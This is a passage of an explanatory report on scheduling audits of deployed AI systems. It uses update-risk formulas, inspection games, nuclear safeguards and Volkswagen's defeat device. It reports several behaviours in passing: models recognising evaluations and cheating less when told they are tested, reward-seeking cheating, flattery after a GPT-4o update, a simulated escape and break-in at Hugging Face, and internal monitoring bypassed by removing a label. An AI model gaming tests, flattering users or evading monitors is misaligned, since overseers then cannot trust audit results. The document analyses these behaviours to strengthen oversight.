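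The newer DeepSeek model favored elite graduates less than the older one in how much it invested, but more in whom it funded. Among founders who received money, the advantage for elite graduates shrank from €30,435 to €9,403. But the newer model funded about 91% of elite graduates, up from 62%, while the share for everyone else stayed close to 56%. An auditor who checked only the size of the investments would have reported an improvement.

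Some findings still hold when the model changes. In all 16 of Facchini's test runs on this pitch, with models from five developers, elite graduates received more money. An auditor who has found this bias in one model has good reason to expect it in the next, but still has to measure how strong it is and where it appears.

### How often do providers release new versions?

In the figures that Gomez and colleagues used for their audit proposal, leading developers released a major model about every 110 days. Smaller releases come faster. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days later. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash 20 days after Gemini 3.7 Flash. DeepSeek made ten releases under one name in 19 months, or roughly one every two months, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Mistral was slower, with about 13 months between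 two versions of its Large model in 2024 and 2025.

The programs built around models change even more often. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 in the ten days between two of the repairs in April 2026. Most of these releases are probably harmless, but one of the faults in that period came from a single line of instructions.

Providers also retire old models, which forces customers to switch. Of the four models that Facchini audited in September 2025, two no longer existed a year later and a third was no longer available through the same service. OpenAI plans to shut down the fourth, GPT-4.1, on 14 January 2027, and gave three months' notice although it normally promises six. Mistral also gave three months' notice instead of six for one of the retired models. Anthropic promises at least 60 days, and Google states no minimum for its stable models. A company with a yearly audit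 could therefore have to replace the audited model long before the next audit.

A model's retirement date can also differ between sellers. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September. Customers who bought access through Amazon therefore had 143 more days to switch.

### A model whose weights stay the same

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. A bank that runs its mortgage assistant on its own copy decides when to replace the model. It can also prove that the copy hasn't changed by computing a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file does. Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each of its models this way, and an auditor can record the code and check it again later.

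Customers who rent an open-weight model from a host don't get this stability automatically. In the largest monitoring study, 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models. Hosts can store the weights with fewer digits to save memory, which may alter the answers. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI disclosed the number format it used for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, while another host, Groq, did not.

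A fixed model can become less suitable even if it runs on the bank's own computers. It will give the same advice after mortgage law changes unless the bank updates its instructions or the documents it consults. The bank may also start lending to self-employed people, whose questions were rare during the last audit. Repeating last year's test would reveal almost nothing, because the same weights, instructions and software should produce nearly the same results. The auditor would need new questions based on this year's law and customers.

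Outsiders keep learning too, and they can experiment on a downloaded copy for as long as they like without the developer seeing their attempts. If they find a way around the copy's restrictions, the developer can publish a safer version but can't make the bank or anyone else install it.

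## Does the interval calculation still hold for a system that is updated?

The formula for eye examinations assumes that the longer a patient waits, the more likely it is that disease has begun. An AI system, however, can stay much the same for months and then change within an hour. Anyone setting an audit interval therefore has to count updates as well as months, and check whether the other conditions behind the medical calculation still hold.

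### Counting updates instead of months

Suppose each update has the same probability, *p*, of introducing a serious fault, meaning one that would make the system fail its audit. Suppose also that updates are independent, so a good or bad one tells us nothing about the next. A system that passed its last audit then gets through *n* updates without a new fault with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The risk that at least one fault has arrived is:

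risk after *n* updates = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this equal to a ceiling, *r*, and solving for *n* gives the number of updates that can pass between audits:

*n* = ln(1 − *r*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded down

Suppose *p* is 0.5%, though nobody has measured the true figure. With the 2.4% ceiling from the Scottish example, the formula gives 4.8, so the system can have four updates between audits, however long they take. A fifth would raise the risk to about 2.5%, above the ceiling.

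| Updates per year | Risk after a year without an audit (illustrative) | Time taken by four updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 4 years |
| 4 | 2.0% | 1 year |
| 12 | 5.8% | 4 months |
| 52 | 22.9% | 4 weeks |
| 365 | 84.0% | 4 days |

A yearly audit suits the provider with four updates a year and is far too rare for the one with 52.

If updates come at a steady pace, the medical formula works again. With *u* updates a year, a planner can replace *h* with the yearly hazard, which is roughly *u* × *p*. But a provider can change *u* suddenly. Moving from quarterly to weekly updates multiplies the hazard by 13, even if the provider prepares each update as carefully as before.

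The result also depends heavily on what counts as an update. The two large monitoring studies in the previous section detected between 0.86 and 2.4 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At those rates, four changes would take between 20 months and nearly five years. Claude Code's version number rose by 15 in ten days, so if each new version counts as an update, four updates would take less than three days.

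Counting updates limits the chance of a fault but not how long it lasts. If a provider makes four updates in the week after a yearly audit, any fault they introduce will last almost a year, compared with only days if it makes them in the week before the next audit. The risk on the day of the audit is 2.0% either way. Under a rule that only counted updates, a provider that made four in January and then stopped would never need another audit.

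Faults can also disappear before anyone audits the system. Ochs and colleagues noted that their model did not allow for retinopathy that recedes between examinations. Providers of AI systems often repair faults between audits, and the seven faults in the previous section lasted between 4 and 34 days. The update formula therefore gives the chance that a fault has appeared since the last audit, which can be much higher than the chance that an auditor will find one still there.

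### Larger and smaller updates

Software engineers had linked the risk of bugs to changes in code long before anyone proposed auditing chatbots. *An Analysis of Bug Distribution in Object Oriented Systems* (2009) compared successive releases of Eclipse, a program for writing software. Units of code whose size or structure had changed since the last release had a 60–70% chance of containing a bug. The chance was slightly lower for new units and much lower for unchanged ones.

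These percentages don't estimate *p*, because most bugs are too small to make a system fail an audit. Programmers may also change troublesome code more often, which would exaggerate the effect of the changes. Still, the results support examining the changed parts of a system more closely.

*Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) describes a model in which a program's reliability changes only when programmers upgrade it. An upgrade can make the program more or less reliable, and the effect depends partly on how much code they modify.

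AI planners can do something similar by giving each update its own probability of introducing a fault:

risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

The probabilities in the next table are again invented.

| Type of update | Chance of a serious fault | Updates allowed under a 2.4% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Small edit to the instructions | 0.1% | 24 |
| New tool or permission | 1% | 2 |
| New model weights | 2% | 1 |

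If a provider combined one new model with four small edits to the instructions, the risk would reach 2.39%, just under the ceiling, and the next edit would make an audit due.

The amount of text or code changed is a poor measure of the size of an update to an AI system. Anthropic's word limit for Claude Code was a single line, and it made the assistant worse at programming. A better measure would combine what the update allows the system to do with how much its answers change in tests, but someone would have to run those tests before assigning the probability.

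For major updates, the true probability could be well above 2%. OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, and an update in April 2025 caused the flattery incident. We can't estimate the usual rate from a case that became famous because it went wrong, but the case does give planners reason to be wary of assuming a very low one.

### Faults without an early stage

Physicians usually have years of warning with diabetic retinopathy, but an AI fault can reach every user at full strength within a day, as the flattery in GPT-4o did. By the time auditors find such a fault, it has already been affecting users.

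Suppose the bank's mortgage assistant holds 10,000 conversations a day, and an update introduces a fault that spoils 1% of them. With yearly audits, the fault lasts for six months on average, and about 18,000 conversations go wrong before an auditor finds it. Monthly audits would cut that to about 1,500. To prevent all of them, the bank would have to find the fault before releasing the update.

Some dangerous tendencies may have an early stage before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that appear to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal. Signs of this can become more common during training and then disappear, because the model stops writing out the relevant reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. The released version may show no trace of behaviour that was visible halfway through training.

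Retinopathy becomes easier to see as it gets worse, but this problem could become harder to see, so more frequent audits of the finished system would not help much. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators also test versions of the model that the developer saved during training.

### Systems that change risk group

Few of the low-risk patients in the Liverpool trial ever moved to a shorter interval, but a provider can update an AI system and change its risk group within a few hours.

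An auditor might assign the lowest risk group, with an audit every five years, to a shop's chatbot that answers questions about opening hours. If, ten days later, the shop lets the chatbot read payment records and issue refunds, it will belong in a stricter group, but its next audit will still be almost five years away.

A series of small changes can have the same effect. The shop might first let the chatbot look up orders, then change delivery addresses, then offer discounts and finally issue refunds, with each step looking minor compared with the one before. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that a system may gain abilities without ever being reassessed if the developer judges each change immaterial by itself. The warning concerns systems that AI companies use internally, which they can retrain regularly on their own data and connect to more and more tools.

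The update formula partly solves this problem because it adds up small risks. Twenty edits that each have a 0.1% chance of a serious fault carry a total risk of 2.0%, the same as one new model in the table above. A rule that ignored every update with a risk below 0.5% would ignore all 20 edits.

A developer can also turn one assessed system into several variants for different purposes, each of which then changes in its own way, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out. If the shop copies its chatbot to handle job applications, the copy needs its own risk group and audit.

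Regulators who classify systems by use face a related difficulty. As Facchini notes, the EU AI Act requires the company that offers a high-risk system to monitor it throughout its life, but the developer of the underlying model decides when that model changes. Facchini found no notice period for such changes in the Act. The company may therefore classify its system correctly without knowing that the system has changed.

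### How much data would it take to estimate *p*?

If *p* were 0.5%, the probability of *n* updates in a row without a serious fault would be 0.995ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 598 updates. A planner who saw about 600 updates without a serious fault could say with 95% confidence that *p* was below 0.5%. If one of the updates introduced a serious fault, the planner would need about 950 in total to reach the same conclusion.

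A provider that updates its system once a week would take eleven and a half years to accumulate 600 updates. At five major updates a year, the pace of GPT-4o in its first year, it would take 120 years. A regulator could collect that many in one year by pooling the records of 150 systems with four updates each, but the answer would be valid only if the updates were comparable and independent.

Updates are not comparable, because a new line of instructions carries different risks from a new model, and even replacing one model with its successor can have very different results from one case to the next. Facchini's start-up tests included four such replacements. The table shows how much more founders from elite universities received on average, counting a rejection as zero.

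| Developer | Advantage for elite graduates, older model | Advantage for elite graduates, newer model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 |

The advantage more than doubled for DeepSeek and fell by about a third for Google. Only DeepSeek's change passed the strictest statistical test, and Mistral's was small enough to be due to chance. The older and newer models were tested a year apart, except for OpenAI's, so something other than the new model could have contributed to the changes. A planner still couldn't take Mistral's replacement as evidence that DeepSeek's would be harmless.

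Updates are also not independent of one another. The same engineers often prepare them using the same tools and tests, so a gap in the tests can let through several bad updates in a row. An update can also expose a weakness that an earlier one left behind, as happened when Anthropic removed an old workaround in August 2025.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, analyze ordinary software without assuming that its runs fail independently. Their model has one probability that a run fails and another that a run fails when the previous run failed.

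Suppose updates come in groups of ten that share the same tests, and the updates in each group are either all sound or all faulty. Then 600 updates provide only as much evidence as 60 independent ones. If none is faulty, the planner can conclude only that *p* is below about 4.9%, roughly ten times the original limit.

The planner also has to know that the 600 updates had no faults. If nobody examined the system after an update, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the update had no faults, especially ones that only an attacker would notice. Eye researchers had results from regular examinations. Ochs and colleagues used only data from patients with at least three screenings, and assumed that any realistic programme would examine new patients twice, a year apart, before setting individual intervals, to catch those whose disease advances quickly. AI regulators would similarly need years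 of frequent audits before they could show that less frequent ones were safe.

#### Does evidence from before an update still count?

Discarding all old results after an update would worsen the shortage of data. Engineers who assess self-driving cars have the same problem, since a car's safety record may not apply after its software or surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the usual choice between counting all the old evidence and counting none of it.

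They consider a car that has driven through a winter without failing and will now drive in the same city in summer. Their unit of evidence is a scenario, a short sequence of events on the road. An assessor starts with two beliefs:

- In each season, there is an 80% chance that the car fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 scenarios.
- There is a 90% chance that summer is no more dangerous than winter.

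Many different probability distributions fit these beliefs. Using conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor updates all of them with the driving record and takes the lowest resulting confidence that the car fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios.

After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the answer is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. In this example, 1,000 old winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 new summer ones. More winter driving would add little.

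An AI auditor could use the same approach to give last year's results some weight after an update. The exact weight wouldn't carry over from the car example, because it depends on the assessor's starting beliefs. In that example, weather and traffic data supported the belief that summer was no worse than winter, because dangerous combinations of conditions made up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones. An AI provider may have little besides its own tests to show that an update is no worse than the previous version, and OpenAI's tests were favourable before the flattery incident.

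The car's software also stayed the same throughout the example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that tests of a car's reliability must use the same version of the software. It adds that carrying over results from an earlier version is probably infeasible for machine-learning components, because engineers can't explain well enough how those components work.

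Researchers have since tried to relax that rule. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists methods that use driving records from before a change, provided the assessor has reason to believe the change was an improvement. The same review describes staged deployment, in which operators limit the risk at first while evidence of safe driving accumulates. An AI provider could similarly give an update to 1% of users and wait for results before releasing it to everyone.

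### Tests that miss the same fault every time

A physician who misses an eye disease has a good chance of finding it at the next examination, because the disease progresses and the physician takes a new photograph. Repeating an AI audit can be less effective. If the auditor's questions don't test the faulty behaviour, the auditor will miss it again by asking the same questions next year, and shortening the interval will only repeat the wrong result more often.

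Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in Hacker-Opus, a model with a strong tendency to pursue rewards. Yet the model was very willing to join a simulation of a real attack, in which OpenAI's internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Auditors therefore need to change some of their tests between audits, while keeping enough of them the same to compare results.

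### Failures that affect every user at once

An interval risk of 2.4% means something different for a group of patients than for one widely used AI model. Among 10,000 patients, there will almost always be between 195 and 285 new cases, close to the average of 240, so the health service can hire enough specialists.

Now suppose 10,000 companies use the same model, and there is a 2.4% chance that an update gives it a serious fault before the next audit. The average number of affected companies is still 240, but the update will affect either none of them (a 97.6% chance) or all 10,000 at once (a 2.4% chance). A regulator might reasonably accept this average when failures are independent but reject it when they happen together, because no one can keep enough staff and spare systems ready for every company to fail at once.

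Using models from several developers provides only partial protection. Facchini tested six models on six kinds of business and found a clear preference for founders from elite universities in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini suggests the models share this preference because developers train them on similar data and in similar ways. Investors who each chose a different model could still have turned away many of the same people.

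A planner can lower the acceptable risk for models that many systems share. In the example with *p* = 0.5%, lowering it from 2.4% to 0.6% would reduce the number of updates allowed between audits from four to one.

Auditors could also save work when many assistants share a model. For 100 assistants built on the same one, a single thorough audit could cover the model, and shorter audits could cover each company's instructions, tools and safeguards. Facchini makes a related proposal that auditors test a property across successive models to learn which problems persist.

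Staggering the audit dates would help too. Suppose 12 companies use the same model and each has a yearly audit, but in a different month. If every auditor can detect a fault in the shared model and warns the other companies, the fault will go unnoticed for about two weeks on average instead of six months. Eye patients don't benefit from one another's appointments in this way. The companies would have to agree to share their findings, and a fault in one company's own instructions would still not be found until that company's audit.

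### Withdrawing a faulty update

An AI fault can be easier to fix than an eye disease, which may need repeated treatment and leave permanent damage. If a provider can restore the earlier version in about a day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, finding a fault a month earlier prevents nearly a month of harm.

Being able to withdraw a faulty update strengthens the case for frequent audits. In the cost-based rule, √(2*a*/*bh*), *b* is the yearly cost of an undetected problem, and it should include only harm that earlier detection could have prevented. If an eye disease and an AI fault are otherwise equally damaging, but treatment prevents half of the later harm from the disease and withdrawing the update prevents all of the later harm from the fault, *b* is twice as large for the AI system. Its best interval is then about 29% shorter.

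If the bank withdraws the update and restores last month's assistant, it will still have to find and compensate the customers who received bad advice. The old version may have faults of its own, including ones that the update had fixed, and it may no longer be available if the developer has retired the model. Returning to an earlier version is also an update, so somebody should check that it worked.

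Governance problems take longer to fix. If auditors find that nobody at the bank has the authority to stop a release, the bank may need months to change its procedures and train its staff. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers publish a plan for carrying out auditors' recommendations and report regularly on their progress. Another audit can then show whether the changes have worked.

### Why keep a calendar?

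Risk can also come from ordinary drift and, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes, from users changing their behaviour in response to a system's answers. Such changes often build up gradually, so the original formula suits them much better than it suits updates.

A planner can put both kinds of risk into one calculation. Let *g* be the yearly hazard from drift and other outside changes:

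risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ × exp(−*gt*)

Suppose, again for illustration, that *g* is 1% a year, *p* is 0.5% and the ceiling is 2.4%. A system without updates would need an audit after 29 months, and each update would make the audit due six months earlier.

| Updates since the last audit | Longest time allowed between audits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 months |
| 1 | 23 months |
| 2 | 17 months |
| 3 | 11 months |
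| 4 | 5 months |
| 5 | audit due at once |

The calendar sets the maximum time between audits, and updates shorten that time. A provider that stops updating its system still has a date for its next audit, whereas it could avoid audits if they were scheduled only by the number of updates.

Several authors doubt that fixed dates are enough. Facchini argues that changes to the model should trigger new audits, rather than a fixed interval, because a developer can make last month's findings obsolete at any time. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* says that quarterly checks of constantly changing systems may amount to "periodic snapshots of moving targets". Charnock and colleagues object that a fixed date may not fall when an audit is most needed, and that frequent reviews continually take up auditors' and developers' time.

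But Facchini's own results show why set audit dates are useful. Facchini found the change in GPT-4.1's biases by repeating the audit after a year. OpenAI's public documents reported no specific change to the model in that time, so an audit that depended on an announcement would not have taken place.

A scheduled audit can also find weaknesses that nobody thought to list as grounds for an audit. In March 2026, an evaluator from METR spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluator found that the monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code. Changing one setting removed the label, and the activity then bypassed the monitoring entirely. Anthropic had agreed to this test as a one-off. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to invite such reviews when they expect a good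 result. A fixed schedule would prevent developers from timing reviews in this way.

A fixed date also makes planning easier. Auditors of advanced AI are scarce, and the developer has to arrange access, office space and staff time for them. After the Hugging Face attack, the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's models at short notice. They had planned two days on site and needed six. They could not question the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. With a regular audit, the investigators could have arrived already knowing the systems and with their access arranged, although this would not have removed every obstacle.

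Repeated audits also show whether a developer has fixed earlier problems and whether its safety work is getting better or worse. For that purpose, fixed dates are best suited to auditing governance and stable controls, as Gomez and colleagues concluded for internal audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a thorough audit once or twice a year for the slower-moving parts of a company, including its governance, safety culture and security. It recommends examining training runs and releases when they happen, and leaving the fastest changes, such as those in a model's everyday behaviour, to automated monitoring. Illinois's SB 315 also sets a yearly schedule for auditing company procedures, requiring large AI developers to hire an outside auditor to check whether they comply with the law's safety requirements.

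Charnock and colleagues would go further and have evaluators work inside AI companies all the time, because the companies change so quickly. They still want the evaluators to publish a detailed report at least every quarter. If a company can't yet host evaluators permanently, they recommend periodic reviews, with extra ones after important events.

Anthropic's current policy similarly uses both fixed dates and releases to trigger assessments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the regular risk reports cover all the company's publicly deployed models, as well as internal models that it thinks could add significant risk. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these reports are in addition to the assessments Anthropic makes when it releases a model. A deployed model therefore appears in the next regular report even if nobody has updated it since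 the last one. Without fixed dates, a provider could go years without an audit by leaving its system unchanged, or by changing it without telling anyone.

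## What if the audited party knows when the audit is coming?

Scheduling an eye examination doesn't change the retina, but a company that knows the date of an audit can fix problems beforehand and let them return afterwards. Even if the company is honest, a model may behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. Surprise audits can catch a company unprepared, but they don't make the auditors' conversations with the model look less like tests.

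### A company that picks its moment

Suppose an auditor visits the bank from the first section every June and checks that staff read customers' complaints about the mortgage assistant. The bank could save money by moving those staff to other work from July through April. The auditor would see a well-run complaints desk every year, but customers would have one for only two months a year.

Game theorists call this an inspection game. An inspector who can make only a few visits faces an inspectee who must follow a rule but would gain by breaking it. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) traces the idea to early work by Dresher and Kuhn on arms-reduction treaties, in which one side wants to cheat secretly and the other plans inspections. Researchers have since applied it to tax inspection and the auditing of accounts.

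In Dresher's game, the inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods. The inspectee breaks the rule in at most one period and can count the visits so far. A visit catches the violation only if both fall in the same period. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a more general version, which makes a small example easy to work out.

In a simple example, a company is audited in one month of the year, and a violation lasts one month. If the audit is always in June, the company can break the rule in any other month without being caught. If the auditor picks the month at random, a violation in January has a 1/12 chance (about 8%) of coinciding with the audit. The company could instead wait until after the audit to break the rule, but it would run out of time if the audit came in December, which also has a 1/12 chance, so either strategy succeeds 11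 times out of 12.

One randomly timed audit a year is a weak defence against short violations. It works better against long ones, since it has a 50% chance of falling during a violation that lasts from January to June.

#### What do penalties and extra visits add?

Suppose a successful violation is worth 1 to the company and getting caught costs it *b*. With *m* visits in 12 months, von Stengel's solution gives the company's expected gain when both sides play as well as they can:

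expected gain = C(11, *m*) / [C(12, 0)*b*ᵐ + C(12, 1)*b*ᵐ⁻¹ + … + C(12, *m*)]

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. With a single visit, the formula reduces to 11/(12 + *b*).

| Visits per year | No penalty | Penalty equal to the gain | Penalty ten times the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

Extra visits and penalties reinforce each other. Going from one visit to four cuts the expected gain by about a quarter with no penalty, and by 98% with a penalty of ten times the gain.

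With only one visit, even the tenfold penalty leaves the company with an expected gain of 0.50, because it can cheat safely once the visit is over. The inspector's best plan is to give the visit a 1 in 22 chance of falling in each month from January to November and a 1 in 2 chance of falling in December. A company that cheats in January then wins 1 with probability 21/22 and loses 10 with probability 1/22, for an average of 0.50. A company that waits until the visit is over gets a safe month half the time, which also averages 0.50.

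The regulator can remove the safe period by making a visit possible every month. Suppose it visits each month with a probability of 1/12, regardless of what happened earlier. That still averages one visit a year, but a violation now has an expected gain of 11/12 − *b*/12, which is negative once the penalty exceeds 11 times the gain. The workload would be irregular, with no visits in about 35% of years and two or more in 26%, so the regulator might also want to keep a maximum interval between visits.

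The regulator can publish the odds of an audit as long as it keeps the dates secret. Michael Maschler showed in the 1960s that an inspector does better by committing openly to a randomised schedule. In von Stengel's version of this result, the inspected party obeys the rule as long as any inspections remain. Von Stengel also found that the best odds don't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, so the inspector can set them without knowing that number.

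Real audits differ from the game in two ways. An auditor can miss a violation that is happening during the visit, which helps the company, but can also find traces of an old one. If the bank has to keep its complaint records until an auditor has seen them, the July staff cuts will show up the following June. Waiting for the visit to pass would no longer help unless the bank also falsified the records. Good record-keeping rules may therefore be more effective than extra visits.

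Surprise also works better for some audits than others. An auditor who only needs to ask the mortgage assistant questions can do so any day through an ordinary customer account, with almost no burden on the bank, but one who needs internal documents and interviews has to arrange them. Surprise adds little if the company supplies all the evidence, as Anthropic did for Jurkovic and colleagues.

### How do nuclear inspectors set their intervals?

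The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has spent decades scheduling inspections of countries that might cheat by diverting nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. Past diversions are too few and too well hidden for the agency to estimate a hazard like the one eye researchers use. It starts instead from the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. The figures below are from the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*.

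| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure compounds, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The goals are partly a compromise, since a state with plutonium metal could finish converting it well before the month was up. The agency may also set longer goals for a country once it has concluded that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, just as a patient with a clear retina can go longer between eye exams.

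The IAEA adds short-notice visits to this calendar. Its standard agreement with states requires at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere, but allows the agency to make some of these inspections without notice. An Additional Protocol, which many states have accepted, lets inspectors already at a site ask to see another building there with two hours' notice. Seals and cameras preserve evidence of what happens between visits.

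An AI regulator could start as the agency does, by asking how long a hidden change would take to do irreversible harm. If a benefits system wrongly stopped people's payments, some might lose their homes within three months, so a yearly audit would come too late. This method doesn't need data on how often AI systems go wrong, which is scarce. But like the AI Act's risk classes, it doesn't account for how likely the harm is, and no practical audit interval is short enough for a fault that does its damage within an hour.

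A company can also restore an earlier version of its AI system in minutes before an audit, whereas missing plutonium is usually still missing when inspectors arrive. The IAEA faces a similar trick, in which a state borrows material from one plant to fill a gap at another during an inspection. It counters this by inspecting both plants at the same time. An AI auditor can likewise test, on the same day, both the version supplied for the audit and the version that customers use.

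### Is the audited version the one customers use?

In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, and it took second place. Meta's announcement called this an experimental chat version, but it was not the model Meta had released for download. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena later tested it. LMArena said Meta had not interpreted its policy as it expected, and changed its rules.

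The ranking was not an audit, but an auditor could be misled in the same way. Providers often change models unannounced, so this could happen even if the provider doesn't intend to deceive anyone. A customer who uses the model over the internet can't check for changes with a hash, because they never see the weights file.

One solution is to compare the system's answers with those of a known copy. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin ran Meta's published Llama weights themselves, gave the same prompts to commercial services offering those models, and tested whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. With an average of only ten answers per prompt, their test typically detected an altered model about 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 services they checked gave answers that did not match Meta's weights. Some of the mismatches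 could be due to compression rather than dishonesty.

If a model's weights are secret, outside auditors can't run it themselves, but they could save its answers from the audit and later compare them with answers from an ordinary customer account to check whether the model has changed. Will Cai and colleagues found in 2025 that comparing text alone is unreliable when the change is subtle or affects only some requests. The probabilities behind the answers reveal more, if the provider discloses them.

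Cryptography offers stronger evidence. During the audit, the provider publishes a short code that commits it to one set of weights. It can later prove mathematically that those weights produced a given answer, without revealing the weights. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. That is far too slow for every conversation but might be fast enough for spot checks.

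A faster method uses secure hardware. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement identifying it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) describes a prototype that runs safety tests inside such an area and lets users check afterwards that they are dealing with the tested model. Users have to trust the chip's maker. The signed statement also has to cover the model's instructions, tools and safeguards, because the bank could rewrite these without changing the weights.

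### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The diesel cars that Volkswagen sent for emissions tests ran the same software as its cars on the road, and that software could recognise a test. Checking that the two versions matched would therefore not have exposed the cheating.

According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, software in Volkswagen cars monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory test, a car runs on rollers through a standard sequence of speeds, and nobody needs to steer. When the readings matched that pattern, the software turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The notice covered about 482,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2015, and Volkswagen later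 said that about 11 million vehicles worldwide had such software.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by testing the cars on public roads with portable measuring equipment. A Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. Volkswagen recalled cars for a software repair in December 2014, but California's regulator tested them again and found little improvement. The company admitted what it had done only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models without an explanation.

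Volkswagen's engineers had written software that recognised the laboratory test, so regulators could have repeated the test every week and passed the cars every time. An AI model can learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, so an honest company can have this problem too.

### Models that suspect a test

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported results from its tests of models before release. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

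Other developers' models do something similar. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The 96% figure measures how often the possibility came up, but not how often it changed what the model did. Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to that effect. Its investigators use tools that read a model's internal signals, and a second model scores how far awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached the threshold, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But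 cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount a good result.

#### Does suspicion change behaviour?

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the LessWrong user peralice (2026), describes a small experiment that tested models on a task that tempts them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of peralice's other tasks designed to tempt it, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had unintended flaws. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls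 it very tentative.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how AI agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, raising its success rate if the stated purpose was correct and lowering it if the purpose was wrong. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also tended to have the largest gaps.

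These results may be compatible. The line in peralice's experiment told the model that it was in a test and also hinted that its behaviour was what mattered. If the hint caused most of the effect, the experiment agrees with Hsu and Arnesen. A model's guess about what the auditor wants may then matter more than its suspicion of a test, and a wrong guess can make a system look worse than it is.

#### Why don't more frequent tests help?

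Suppose, for illustration, that a model breaks a rule in 10% of the cases it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests, and that it classifies 96% of test cases as tests and all customer cases as real. If an auditor runs 1,000 test cases, the model will classify 40 as real and break the rule in about four of them. The auditor will report a failure rate of about 0.4%, while customers experience 10%.

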